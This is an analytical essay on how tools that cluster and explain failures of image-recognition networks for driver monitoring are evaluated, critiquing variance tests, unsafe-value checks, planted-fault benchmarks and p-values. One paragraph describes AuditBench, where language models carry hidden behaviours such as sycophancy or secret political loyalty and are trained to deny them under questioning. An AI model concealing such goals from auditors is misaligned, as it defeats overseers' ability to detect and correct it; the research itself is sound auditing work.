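SEDE generates new images for each cluster, and Fahmy and colleagues compared the variance within a cluster with the variance among randomly generated images, most of which the network may well get right. With this baseline, even an arbitrary cluster can score high if all the failures share a trait. For example, suppose a network fails only when the head is turned between 50 and 90 degrees to the right, in a simulator that turns heads by up to 90 degrees either way. The variance in head angle among any handful of failures would be about 95% lower than among random images, but about the same as among the other failures.

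HUDD's reference set, the other failures, has the opposite weakness. If every failure involves a turned head, no cluster will stand out for it, and the measure will miss what the failures have in common. Comparing a cluster with other failures tests whether the tool has separated them from one another, while comparing it with random images tests whether it occupies an unusual part of the input space. It would be easy to report both.

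The SEDE evaluation used 26 clusters of 25 generated images each and a random set of 1,500 images. For each cluster, Fahmy and colleagues plotted the reduction in every parameter's variance relative to the random images. In 20 of the 26 clusters, the third quartile of these reductions was above 0.5, meaning that at least a quarter of the parameters had less than half the variance they had in the random images. That is about four of the 13 parameters in the simpler simulator and about six of the 23 in the more realistic one. In all but one cluster, at least one parameter had a reduction above 0.8. Random groups of 25 images would almost never have so many parameters with such low variance.

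Fahmy and colleagues take this to show that several parameters have to combine to make the network fail. That is possible, but the search that generated the images could produce the same pattern. Images derived from one another may have inherited the same settings, and the search varied the settings much more for some networks than for others. After 40 hours, the average distance between the settings of two images was 0.211 for the landmark network but only 0.014 for HPD-F, a head-pose network that uses the same simulator. When images are that similar, many parameters will have low variance whether or not they affect the network. One parameter is also the number of a preset face, and the variance of those numbers means very little.

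HUDD produced 31 clusters for these networks, but Fahmy and colleagues excluded five for which SEDE could not generate suitable images, leaving 26. In one of the five, the cause may be jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. If these five count as failures of the tool, the success rate falls from 77% to 65%.

### Unsafe values

Fahmy and colleagues tested for causes as well as coherence by comparing the clusters with the unsafe values at which they expected errors. Most of these values are either borders between two of the network's classes, where a small difference changes the right answer, or extreme positions that hide part of the eye or face.

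| Network | Parameter | Unsafe values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD, OC | Gaze angle | 22.5°, 67.5° and so on, every 45° | Borders between the eight directions |
| GD, OC | Eye opening | 20 and 64 pixels | Border between closed and open; abnormally open |
| GD, OC | Horizontal head angle | 160° and 220° | Head turned fully to one side |
| GD, OC | Vertical head angle | 20° and 340° | Head fully up or down |
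| GD, OC | Distance from pupil centre to iris centre | Below 11.5 pixels | Eye looks straight ahead |
| GD, OC | Distance from pupil to either eyelid | Below −16 pixels | Eyelid hides most of the pupil |
| HPD | Head angle, first axis | −28.88°, −10°, 0°, 10°, 21.35° | Extremes, class borders, middle |
| HPD | Head angle, second axis | −88.10°, −10°, 0°, 10°, 74.17° | Extremes, class borders, middle |

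A cluster is explanatory if one of these parameters has a variance reduction of at least 50% and the cluster's average for that parameter is close to an unsafe value. For the last two eye parameters, which are unsafe when low, the average must be at or below the limit. For the others, the unsafe values divide the parameter's range into subranges, and the average must be within 25% of a subrange's length from an unsafe value.

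By this definition, 13 of 15 HUDD clusters were explanatory for GD, 8 of 14 for OC and 15 of 17 for HPD. (HUDD produced 16 clusters for GD, and Fahmy and colleagues don't explain why they counted 15.) For SAFE, Attaoui and colleagues report medians over ten trainings of 86% for GD, 100% for OC and 90% for HPD, with a lowest result of 83%. SAFE's median for GD is about the same as HUDD's result.

FLD is missing from this test, as it was from the SAFE questionnaire, because nobody could list unsafe values for it. One obstacle was that IEE's simulator doesn't export the shape of the features it draws, such as whether the lips are thick.

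### The clusters that did not qualify

Ten HUDD clusters failed the test, and Fahmy and colleagues looked at the images in each to find out why. The six OC clusters contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes or pupils partly covered by the eyelid. The simulator has no setting for almond-shaped eyes, and the researchers had no measure for a partly covered pupil. The images in one of the GD clusters also had partly covered pupils in common. The images in the two HPD clusters showed white teeth, which no parameter records.

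In the remaining GD cluster, the variance of the distance between pupil and iris centres fell by 44%, just short of the threshold. Fahmy and colleagues call the threshold arbitrary and say that the eyes in this cluster are clearly abnormally open. This explanation is puzzling because eye opening is one of the 13 parameters, with 64 pixels listed as abnormally open. If the eyes shared this trait, one would expect the cluster to meet the threshold through that parameter.

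They conclude that all the clusters have plausible causes, including the ten that failed. Their reading of the images may be correct, and the teeth are a convincing case. But if researchers can explain away any failed cluster by looking at its images and naming something they share, no result could have counted against HUDD. A stricter test would mix the failed clusters with random groups of failures and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to name a shared trait in each.

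The test misses some causes even though they involve only recorded parameters. A shadow on the face depends on both the light and the head's orientation, so each parameter could vary widely within a cluster of such images. Researchers can't run the test at all when they receive rendered images without their settings, as happened with the SVIRO dataset in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*.

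### How close is close?

The borders between gaze directions are 45 degrees apart, so an average counts as close to a border if it lies within 11.25 degrees of it. Because every sector has a border at each end, half of all possible gaze angles are close to an unsafe value. Half of any other subrange with unsafe values at both ends is also close to one, and such subranges cover the entire listed range of both HPD head angles. For these angles, the threshold for closeness varies with the gap between neighbouring unsafe values. Between 0 and 10 degrees, an average must be within 2.5 degrees of either end. Above 10 degrees, the next unsafe value is 74.17, so an average of 26 degrees still counts as close to 10.

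The 50% threshold makes this worse for gaze angles. If the failures spread evenly around the circle, a cluster can halve the variance and still cover about 255 degrees, which is more than five of the eight directions. Its average may happen to lie near a border, but that wouldn't tell an engineer anything about the individual images. For all the images to lie within 11.25 degrees of one border, the reduction would have to be about 99.6%. (An ordinary variance also treats 359 degrees and 1 degree as far apart, so a calculation that doesn't allow for this will misjudge clusters of eyes that look in that direction.)

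The closeness test can reject good clusters too. Suppose half the images in a cluster lie at one border of the top-left sector and half at the other. Every image is a borderline case, but their average is in the middle of the sector, far from both borders.

The second test removed very few clusters. Across GD, OC and HPD, 40 HUDD clusters had a parameter with at least a 50% reduction, and 36 of them were also explanatory. This may be partly because a cluster needs only one matching parameter. If an HPD cluster is tight in both head angles, but at positions unrelated to the unsafe values, it has about a 75% chance of matching on at least one. With 17 such clusters, 15 or more would be explanatory about one time in six, so HUDD's result of 15 out of 17 for HPD could be luck. If the clusters are tight in only one angle, the chance of a match is 50%, and that result would be very unlikely. These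 calculations are also new, and the published results don't show which case applies.

### Coverage of unsafe values

Attaoui and colleagues also measured the percentage of unsafe values that had at least one cluster nearby. SAFE's medians were 92% for GD, 64% for OC and 80% for HPD, compared with 71%, 50% and 60% for HUDD. They reason that a good tool should cover every unsafe value, because the simulators sample parameters evenly and each unsafe value is therefore equally likely to appear in the test images.

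This would follow if the network failed near every value on the list. If a network copes well with heads turned fully to the right, it will produce few failures there, and a tool that finds no cluster there is correct. SAFE also had more clusters for each of these networks (24 to 26, against 14 to 17), so it had more chances to land near a value. The listed values also changed within the study. The coverage results use 25 pixels for the eye opening and −14 for the pupil, while the definitions use 20 and 64 for the opening and −16 for the pupil. Because the test depends on distances to these values, such changes can move clusters across the threshold.

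Attaoui and colleagues add that 90% of SAFE's clusters cover a unique set of unsafe values and that the rest differ in some other parameter. They infer that the clusters help to tell distinct causes apart. Any two groups of images will probably differ in some parameter, so the finding about the remaining clusters is weak evidence. Whether each cluster has its own cause matters beyond these tools because other researchers count clusters as faults. If a method splits one cause into six clusters, they will count six faults. *CAFD* (2026), which concerns fault detection in neural networks, counts clusters because one fault can cause many failures, which makes the number of failures a misleading score for a test set. It adopts a clustering method by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who checked by hand that different clusters had different root causes.

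### Shuffling the clusters

A researcher who has the simulator's records can avoid most of the guesswork about chance by running a permutation test. She keeps the number and sizes of the clusters but reassigns the failure-inducing images to them at random, then calculates the percentages of clusters that pass at 50%, that pass at 90% and that are explanatory. She does this 999 times and compares the tool's percentages with the shuffled ones. If no shuffle does as well as the tool, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

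Each image keeps its full list of parameter values during the shuffle, so the correlations between parameters are preserved, and the test doesn't assume normal distributions. The test also accounts for small cluster sizes, because small clusters will score well after shuffling too, and for where the failures lie. A gaze network presumably makes most of its errors near the borders between directions, so even an arbitrary group of failures with similar gaze angles will tend to have an average near a border. The calculation takes seconds or minutes because it doesn't require rendering images or running the network again.

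Random groups are easy to beat. An engineer could sort the GD failures by the correct direction without any analysis tool. Each group would cover at most 45 degrees of gaze angle, which would reduce variance by about 98% and pass the 90% threshold. If she sorted by both the correct direction and the network's wrong answer, many groups would consist of images near the border between the two, and these would probably also qualify as explanatory. HUDD seems to do more than this kind of sorting. In Fahmy and colleagues' examples, one cluster combines different wrong answers because all the eyes look straight ahead, and two clusters with the same wrong answer have different causes. To measure the gain over simple sorting, one could shuffle images only among those with the same correct and predicted answers. A tool that still beat the shuffled clusters would have found something that can't be learned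 from the labels alone.

### Why a shared trait need not be a cause

A tool may pass a permutation test even if it groups failures by an irrelevant parameter. Suppose it sorted the failures into four equal groups by iris size. If iris sizes are evenly spread, each group would have a variance reduction of 94% for that parameter, far beyond chance, even if iris size has no effect on the network's output. Unsafe values are meant to rule this out, but they are based on how the researchers expected the network to behave rather than how it does.

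The OC results illustrate the problem. GD and OC have the same list of unsafe values, so a cluster of OC failures can qualify because its average gaze angle is near a border between two gaze directions. Those borders matter to a network that classifies gaze direction, but OC only decides whether the eye is open. In Attaoui and colleagues' examples, both tools have OC clusters near 247.5 and 292.5 degrees, the two borders of the bottom-centre direction. People lower their eyelids when they look down, so the lowered eyelids could be causing these failures, in which case the border is irrelevant.

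The test set already contains the most helpful evidence, because the simulator settings are known for the images the network got right as well as those it got wrong. GD fails on about 4% of its test images. If it also fails on 4% of images with the head turned beyond 210 degrees, the turned head isn't the cause, even if all the images in a cluster have head angles close to 215 degrees. If it fails on 30% of them, the turned head probably is the cause. Where the simulator draws each setting at random and independently of the others, this comparison is close to a randomised experiment, because images with turned heads won't differ systematically in lighting or iris size. The comparison works less well for measures computed from the finished image, such as the distance from pupil to eyelid, because they depend on several settings at once. Anyone who tries many ranges of many parameters should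 choose the ranges on one half of the images and calculate the failure rates on the other, because a few ranges will have high failure rates by chance.

The variance and unsafe-value tests for HUDD and SAFE use only the network's failures and ignore the images it gets right. This omission is serious for HPD because the network fails on 56% of its test images, so almost any common trait will also be common among the failures. No simulator parameter records the visible teeth, so checking their effect would require darkening the teeth in those images and seeing whether the network then gets the images right.

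## Planted faults with a known answer

Darkening the teeth in a failing image would test a suspected cause by removing it. Researchers can also add a cause, by altering an image that the network gets right until the network gets it wrong. For instance, they might blur the image or draw a mask over the driver's mouth. They then know why the network fails on that image. They run the tool on a mixture of these failures, without giving it the record of which image has which alteration, and count how many of the planted causes it recovers.

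A planted fault gives better evidence of cause than a match between simulator settings and a list of expected weaknesses, because the network handled the same image correctly before the change. But the experimenter chooses which faults to plant, and a tool that finds them may still miss the faults a network has naturally.

### Purity, coverage and duplication

The purity of a cluster $C$ is the share of its images that have its most common planted cause. If $C_f$ is the set of images in the cluster with planted cause $f$, then

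$$P_C = \max_f \frac{|C_f|}{|C|} .$$

Coverage is the percentage of planted causes that at least one cluster captures, where a cluster captures a cause if at least 90% of its images have that cause. Duplication is the number of clusters divided by the number of causes covered.

Suppose a researcher blurs 20 images, darkens another 20, adds a mask to 5, and mixes in 2 failures that she hasn't altered. The tool returns five clusters:

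| Cluster | Blur | Darkness | Mask | Unaltered | Purity | Captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | Blur |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% | Blur |
| C | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 100% | Darkness |
| D | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 70% | Nothing |
| E | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 60% | Nothing |

Average purity is 84%, coverage is 67% (two of three causes), and duplication is 2.5 (5/2). If a simple majority were enough to capture a cause, cluster E would capture the mask, raising coverage to 100% and lowering duplication to 1.7, even though the clusters would be the same.

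Purity and coverage also favor tools that split their clusters. A tool that put every image in its own cluster would score 100% on both. Only duplication, which would rise to 15, would show that the tool hadn't grouped any images.

### A comparison of 99 pipelines

The Luxembourg team used these scores in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* to compare 99 pipelines, which are variants of HUDD and SAFE with different components. They explain that the failures already in a test set can't supply the known answers, because what such images have in common may be only partly visible, as with a shadow on a face, and people may disagree about whether an image is too dark.

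The team therefore altered test images that the networks had classified correctly. They used nine alterations: a hand in front of the face, a mask, sunglasses, eyeglasses, random noise, blur, darkness, a shrunken picture with a black border, and an unfamiliar object on the back seat. The six networks were the gaze, eye-opening and head-pose networks (GD, OC and HPD), one that checks the rear seats for unattended children, one that predicts steering angles, and one that locates other cars. The team applied between four and eight of the alterations to each network's images, for a total of 29 planted causes. For a given network, every cause had the same number of images, and the team added an equally large group of unaltered images on which the network had failed.

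A pipeline has three parts:

- Features: the numbers that describe each image. They came from HUDD's heatmaps, from LRP heatmaps of the input picture, from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild images), or from one of four public image-recognition networks. The team used each public network both as it was and after fine-tuning, which means further training on the product's own images. That makes 11 options.
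- Compression: principal component analysis (PCA), UMAP, which squeezes the features into two dimensions while keeping similar images close together, or no compression.
- Clustering: K-means, which sorts images around a set number of centres, DBSCAN, or HDBSCAN, a version of DBSCAN that copes with clusters of different densities.

The table shows average scores over the six networks for some of the 99 combinations. None of these used fine-tuning.

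| Features | Compression | Clustering | Purity | Coverage | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.3% | 96.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.9% | 93.3% | 6.6 |
| Inception-V3 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 90.7% | 100% | 5.6 |
| Xception | UMAP | DBSCAN | 88.8% | 90.0% | 3.9 |
| ResNet-50 | None | HDBSCAN | 93.8% | 80.8% | 11.8 |
| VGG-16 | PCA | DBSCAN | 87.7% | 54.6% | not reported |
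| HUDD heatmaps | UMAP | DBSCAN | 63.1% | 76.7% | not reported |

The team recommends the pipeline in the top row. The combination of UMAP and DBSCAN clearly matters, because the VGG-16 pipeline with PCA, the closest of the 99 pipelines to the original SAFE, covered little more than half the causes. The evidence for choosing VGG-16 over the other public networks is much weaker. VGG-16 covered 28 of the 29 causes, Inception-V3 covered all 29, and ResNet-50 had slightly purer clusters than either.

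K-means shows why purity isn't enough. With VGG-16 features and no compression, it reached 93.2% purity with just 19 clusters across all six networks. Since a cluster can capture only one cause under the 90% rule, at least ten of the 29 causes must have gone uncovered. (The detailed results nevertheless credit this pipeline with seven of the eight head-pose causes, from what another table lists as five clusters. Both can't be right.)

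Fine-tuning made the results much worse. Most fine-tuned K-means pipelines scored about 26% purity on the gaze network, roughly what random clusters of 50 images would score. The team suggests that fine-tuning on images without planted faults made the public networks lose the general features that had captured the alterations.

### Rare causes

Equal numbers of images per cause make the task easier, since a cause that accounts for a fifth of the failures is hard to miss. The team therefore built ten more sets of failures for each network, with random numbers of images per cause, and ran the eight best pipelines on them. They called a cause infrequent if it made up less than 18% of the images in its set, which was the median share.

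For infrequent causes, the recommended pipeline kept a purity of 94%, but its coverage fell to 85%, compared with 100% for frequent causes. Inception-V3 covered 82% of the infrequent causes, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.55). The K-means pipelines covered between 34% and 51%. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it scatters the few images with an infrequent cause across clusters that belong to other causes.

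An engineer wouldn't call most of these causes rare, since 18% of the failures in the gaze network's original test set would be almost 1,000 images. The team found that no pipeline did well on causes that made up less than 5% of a set. For causes between 5% and 20%, the recommended pipeline covered more than 90%. So the abstract's statement that the results hold for causes seen in "a small percentage of the failing images" is true only for causes that make up at least about 5% of those images, and the conditions that manual inspection is most likely to miss are rarer than that.

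### The same pipelines on natural failures

The team also tested the pipelines on natural failures of GD, OC and HPD. They treated each unsafe value as a failure scenario, except for two OC values that they merged. This gave nine scenarios for GD, two for OC and eight for HPD. They then assigned each scenario the test-set failures with settings close to its unsafe value. An image could belong to several scenarios. They excluded images that fitted none, which removed 44% of OC's failures and 45% of HPD's.

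The recommended pipeline covered 100% of the scenarios with an average purity of 87%, and the team concludes that the best pipeline for planted faults is also the best for natural ones. The rule for coverage was looser this time, because a cluster covered whichever scenario had the most images in it, with no 90% threshold. (One HPD scenario contained no images at all, so it can't have counted.)

The purity should also be compared with what random clusters would score. Of the 283 OC images, 279 belong to the same scenario, so a random group of them would be about 99% pure. The largest HPD scenario contains half of that network's images, and the largest GD scenario contains 16%. Averaged over the three networks, large random clusters would score about 55%. Against that baseline, 87% is good but not near-perfect, and the fine-tuned pipelines in the team's comparison, which scored between 52%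 and 55%, may have found nothing.

OC's coverage is fragile for the same reason. Only four images lie outside the dominant scenario, and a cluster can't contain more images from the other scenario unless it includes at least one of those four.

The team had to leave out the rear-seat network, whose SVIRO images lack simulator settings. This is unfortunate because the recommended pipeline did worst on that network's planted faults, reaching 80% purity and missing one of the five causes.

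### Benchmarks for error slices

The Luxembourg team planted faults in the images without changing the networks. Researchers outside safety engineering more often plant faults in the network through its training data, so that it performs badly on an error slice, a subset of the data that shares a feature. They then test whether a slice-discovery method can find the slice.

In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted slices in three ways. For a rare slice, they cut a subclass to 1–10% of its class. For a correlation slice, they linked the right answer to an irrelevant feature, so that the network would rely on it and fail where the link broke. For a noisy-label slice, they gave wrong labels to up to 30% of a subclass. They kept a trained network only if its accuracy was at least ten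 points lower on the slice.

Their score was precision-at-10. For every planted slice $S_i^*$ and every group $S_j$ that the method returns, the score is the share of the group's ten top-ranked images that belong to the slice. The best group counts, and the final score averages over the $t$ planted slices:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\max_j P_{10}(S_i^*, S_j) .$$

Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, correctly identified 36% of the slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. It also describes each slice in words, and the description was exactly right in 35% of the tests. However, a baseline that only sorted images by correct and predicted label did better than Domino on correlation slices in photographs.

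Precision-at-10 does not penalize false alarms (useless groups), so a method that returns more groups has more chances of a good match. Counting false alarms requires knowing every fault in the network, which is practically impossible with real photographs.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* by using drawings of simple shapes. Their framework, SpotCheck, trains a network to detect whether a picture contains a square. It plants a fault by mislabelling all training images with a certain combination of features, such as a square and a blue circle. Plumb and colleagues then checked that accuracy was close to zero on those combinations and about 99% on everything else, so any other group a method reported was a false alarm.

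The experiment tested four methods on 100 networks with one to three faults each. A method counted as finding a fault if the groups it returned were at least 80% correct and together contained at least 80% of the affected images. A repeat of the experiment used photographs from COCO, a public collection, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Faults found, shapes | False alarms, shapes | Faults found, photographs |
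|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method did much worse on photographs, despite the easier thresholds, and Spotlight fell from second place to third. Plumb and colleagues warn against reading the scores on shapes as estimates for realistic images. They put more weight on patterns that appeared in both experiments, such as the drop in performance as the number of faults grew. Many failures on shapes happened because a method merged two faults into one group.

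Newer work has mostly kept Eyuboglu and colleagues' scoring method. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) introduces a method that beats Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot on 886 public tests from dcbench, another collection by Eyuboglu and colleagues. *CB-SLICE* (2026) adds a score for the share of the whole matched group that belongs to the planted slice. This closes one gap, since a poor group can still have ten good images at the top. *GH-ESD* (2025), which looks for errors on individual objects within a picture, explains that researchers rarely report recall because a method may split a planted slice in two or merge it with its neighbour. Whether that counts as a success depends on the matching rule, as it did in the toy example.

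### Planted faults can be too easy to see

In the 99-pipeline study, 24 of the 29 causes were noise, blur, darkness or shrinking, which change the whole picture. The blur had a radius of 30 pixels, which must leave little of a face in a picture 320 pixels wide. A program that sorts images by general appearance will find such faults easily, even if it uses no information about the failing network. The recommended pipeline is such a program.

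HUDD's heatmaps are at a disadvantage here, as the team acknowledges. The network may fail on two blurred images for different reasons, such as a shadow on the mouth in one and a shadow on the eyes in the other, and HUDD may put them in different clusters. This counts as an error under the answer key because both images are blurred, but the separate clusters might equally be a more accurate account of what went wrong inside the network.

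The natural failures give some support to this reading. HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN produced the purest clusters there, with 92% purity and 91% coverage. On planted faults, more than 30 other pipelines produced purer clusters. But *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* gives two incompatible figures for this pipeline's purity on the planted faults of GD, OC and HPD. A summary table gives 99%, while the detailed results average 66%. If the detailed results are right, the planted faults made HUDD's heatmaps look far worse than the natural failures did.

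The slice benchmarks gave similar results. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that features from the failing network did worst on rare and noisy-label slices, but did nearly as well as outside features on correlation slices. That makes sense, because a network that relies on an irrelevant feature has to represent it. Whether a tool should use the network's internal features therefore depends on the type of fault, and an experimenter can favour either approach by choosing which faults to plant.

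Planting a harmless alteration would help distinguish tools that find causes of failure from tools that find visible differences. The experimenter could tint a random half of the failure images slightly blue, after checking that the tint doesn't affect the network's output. A tool that groups images by cause should ignore the tint, but one that groups them by appearance may well put tinted and untinted images in separate clusters. In the 99-pipeline study, every planted alteration was also a cause of failure, so the experiment couldn't distinguish these two kinds of tool.

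Natural faults are also less separate than planted ones. *HiBug2* (2025) defines error slices by combinations of tags, such as a white object or a sitting pose. Repairing one slice improved performance on others that shared a tag with it, so the slices were not distinct bugs. In the Luxembourg experiment, the masks and blurred images never overlapped because each image had one alteration, and none of the planted causes depended on several conditions at once, as the shadows on faces do. SpotCheck comes closer, because each of its faults requires a combination of five to seven features. Three of the four methods were worse at detecting the more specific combinations.

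### Grading the difficulty

To answer the objection that planted faults are too easy to find, an experimenter can plant the same fault at several strengths and report where the tool stops finding it. The Luxembourg team partly did this for darkness by choosing the mildest setting that caused failures. If they had tested a full range of settings, they could have shown how visible a fault must be for each pipeline to detect it.

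In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as sycophancy or a secret political loyalty. They trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, then had an automated agent investigate them with different sets of auditing tools. The agent's success depended heavily on how they had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made the audit harder. If they had used only one planting method, the same tools could have looked much better or much worse.

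### Real faults that count as mistakes

A network with a planted fault usually has natural ones too. If a tool reports a natural fault, it loses marks for a correct finding, because that fault isn't in the answer key. Eyuboglu and colleagues dealt with this by running many of their tests on simulated models, in which a program generates the predictions instead of a network. The program makes more errors inside the planted slice and random errors elsewhere, so there is probably nothing else to find. These tests are less realistic, however. On photographs, the image features used by their tool, Domino, beat the next-best features by nine points with simulated models, but there was no difference with trained networks.

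The 99-pipeline study ignores clusters that contain no altered images, on the assumption that they reflect natural causes. A tool is therefore not penalized for finding a real fault, but neither is it penalized for producing meaningless clusters of unaltered failures. Once a cluster contains a single altered image, it is scored. A cluster of nine images with borderline gaze angles and one with a blurred eye has a purity of 10%, even though its meaning would be clear to an engineer.

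Tests with no planted fault would also be useful, because tools find patterns in noise. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) shows how easily this happens with language models. SliceLine, a program that searches for subgroups with many errors, found groups with error rates of 55–57% on one public benchmark and 85–93% on another. A stricter audit, which calibrates candidate explanations against decoys and checks them on held-out data, confirmed none of the explanations it tested on either benchmark. One candidate had looked strong, but its effect shrank from −0.36 to −0.05 on the held-out data. A tool for vision networks would deserve the same suspicion if it reported confident root causes for randomly chosen failures, which an experimenter can check in an afternoon.

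### Who plants the faults

PlaneSpot came first on SpotCheck, which the same researchers developed. On the dcbench tests in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, it usually came last of four methods. Domino, whose developers also built dcbench, usually came second, behind the paper's new method. This can happen without cheating, because researchers who believe that faults take a certain form will design a tool for that form and then plant faults of the same form to test it.

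The obvious remedy is for someone else to plant the faults. The new method won on a benchmark that others had built, which is more convincing than a win on faults its developers had planted. But the benchmark had been public for about three years, and anyone can adjust a method until it does well on faults whose answers are available. For a safety-analysis tool, a supplier such as IEE could ask engineers who have never seen the tool to plant faults based on problems they have met in past products, and keep the answer key secret until the results are in.

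## Testing findings on new images, by retraining and on real data

A tool that finds planted faults may still be wrong about a network's natural faults, whose correct explanations aren't known in advance. But its findings about natural faults can be checked by testing what they predict. If a head-pose network fails because heads are turned beyond 50 degrees, it should fail on new images of such heads and improve after training on more of them. If the finding came from a simulator, it should also hold for real faces. Researchers have tried versions of all three checks on HUDD and SEDE, and the published results are strongest for predicting new failures.

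### From a cluster to 500 new images

SEDE learns its rules from very little data. For each cluster of real photographs, it generates at most 25 simulated images on which the network fails and 25 on which the network succeeds, and PART looks for simulator-parameter thresholds that separate the two groups. With 13 or 23 parameters to choose from, PART could easily find thresholds that fit only these images. Testing the rules on new images guards against this.

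SEDE turns PART's ordered list of rules into a single expression. It takes each rule that predicts failure, adds the condition that no earlier rule applies, and joins these with "or". In the earlier example, the expression described a head turned by more than 50.34 degrees, or one turned less far but also tilted.

To test an expression, Fahmy and colleagues rendered 500 images, drawing a random value for each parameter from its permitted range for each image. Nobody had to label the images, because the parameter values determine the correct answer. Rendering the images for one expression takes about three hours with the simpler simulator, at 20 seconds per image, and about 14 hours with the more realistic one, at 100 seconds per image. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on 500 random images from the same simulator.

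The most extreme head-pose result came from cluster 3 of HPD-F, one of the two head-pose networks. HPD-F gets 87.0% of random images right, which is about 65 failures in 500. On the 500 images rendered from the cluster's expression, it got only 6.2% right, with 469 failures, a drop too large for overfitting to a few dozen images to explain.

The other expressions did less well. The averages below come from the accuracies that Fahmy and colleagues list for each cluster.

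| Network | Clusters tested | Accuracy on random images | Accuracy under the rules | Average under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD-F | 7 | 87.0% | 6.2–79.8% | 50.0% |
| HPD-H | 10 | 85.2% | 34.0–66.6% | 49.2% |
| FLD | 9 | 43.2% | 2.0–39.2% | 26.0% |

Fahmy and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls by at least 30 percentage points on average. That is true of the average over the three networks, but the accuracy of the landmark network, FLD, falls by only 17 points.

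Fahmy and colleagues also say that the expressions delimit an "unsafe space", but failure rates within it vary widely. Under the weakest HPD-F rule, the network fails on 20% of images instead of 13%, so someone who used the rule to predict failures would be wrong four times out of five. HPD-F fails on more than half the images under only two of its seven rules, and HPD-H under four of its ten. FLD does so under all nine of its rules, but it also fails on 57% of random images. To estimate risk, an engineer therefore needs each rule's failure rate as well as the rule itself. The experiment supplies these rates, which are arguably more useful than the significance tests on which Fahmy and colleagues base their conclusion.

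### How many rules pass

Accuracy under the rules differed significantly from accuracy on random images for 25 of the 26 clusters, using Fisher's exact test at the usual 5% level. If none of the rules had any effect, 26 tests at that level would produce about one significant result on average, so the threshold should be stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.0019, and 21 of the published p-values fall below that. Holm's method, which is less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/26, the next with 0.05/25 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. 23 rules pass by this method.

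However, the published p-values can't all be right. FLD's cluster 20 has an accuracy of 30.0% and a p-value of $9.19 \times 10^{-88}$, while cluster 25 has an accuracy of 2.0% and a p-value of $2.49 \times 10^{-58}$. Both use the same baseline and the same number of images, so cluster 25 should have the smaller p-value because its accuracy drops much further. With 500 images in each group, the p-value for cluster 20 should be about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Other published values are too large. One HPD-F rule lowers accuracy from 87.0% to 73.0%, and the paper gives p = 0.019, but the correct value is below one in a million.

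When the p-values are recalculated from the accuracies, 24 rules pass the Bonferroni correction and 25 pass the Holm correction. This supports the original count of 25, although the published p-values are unreliable.

The bigger problem is that the 96% success rate Fahmy and colleagues report (25 of 26 clusters) excludes five clusters for which SEDE could not generate suitable images, three of them among HPD-F's ten. An engineer who runs SEDE on her own network cares about all her clusters, so the more relevant rate is 25 of 31, or 81%.

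### A region is not yet a condition

The experiment didn't test whether the network fails on heads turned beyond 50 degrees regardless of the lighting, but an engineer who reads the finding will assume that it does. PART's example list includes only two parameters, the turn and the tilt of the head. The simpler simulator has 13, and SEDE restricts the other 11 to the ranges it found among the failing images. For HPD-F, the search produced images with very similar settings, so these ranges may be narrow. The 500 new images would then closely resemble images already known to fail, and the network might fail on them because of the lamp's position.

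So the test establishes that the network fails more often in a region of the simulator's settings, but not which of the region's boundaries matter. Lifting one restriction at a time would identify them. If the failure rate stays high when the lamp can be anywhere, the lamp's position is irrelevant. If the rate falls back towards 13% when the head can turn either way, the head angle matters. Doing this for all 13 parameters would take about 36 hours of rendering per cluster, slightly less than SEDE's first search.

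Joining alternatives with "or" can also hide differences between them, because each expression gets a single accuracy. In the example, the network might fail on nearly every head turned beyond 50 degrees but do perfectly well on the tilted heads, and the combined accuracy would still look good. Reporting the accuracy of each alternative separately would take no extra work.

Fahmy and colleagues also don't report how many of the network's failures the rules account for. One could count the failures among the random images that match at least one expression. If seven narrow rules together covered a tenth of HPD-F's failures, the safety analysis would miss most of the failures even if each rule were accurate.

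### Distances that the tool has already minimised

Before testing the rules, Fahmy and colleagues checked whether each of SEDE's simulated images was close to the centre of the cluster it was meant to represent. They measured closeness by the distance between heatmaps, which are HUDD's records of which neurons drove the output. On average, SEDE's images were closer to the centre than random failing images by 81% for HPD-F, 55% for HPD-H and 25% for FLD, and the difference was significant for every cluster.

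This result was almost guaranteed. HUDD built the clusters from heatmap distances, and SEDE's search looked for images with a small heatmap distance from the cluster's centre, keeping only those within its radius. The small distances of the surviving images confirm that the search program works. They don't show that the simulated images have the same cause of failure as the photographs, which the later steps assume. Fahmy and colleagues justify the measure by saying that it was used to generate the clusters, but this is why it can't serve as independent evidence.

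Even membership of an FLD cluster may mean little, because a typical random failing image would probably count as a member of the widest one. That cluster has a radius of 74.65, and random failing images lie on average 72.75 or less from the centre of every cluster tested.

Scores that measure how neat a set of clusters is have the same weakness. The silhouette index compares an image's average distance $a$ from the other images in its cluster with its average distance $b$ from those in the nearest other cluster:

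$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} .$$

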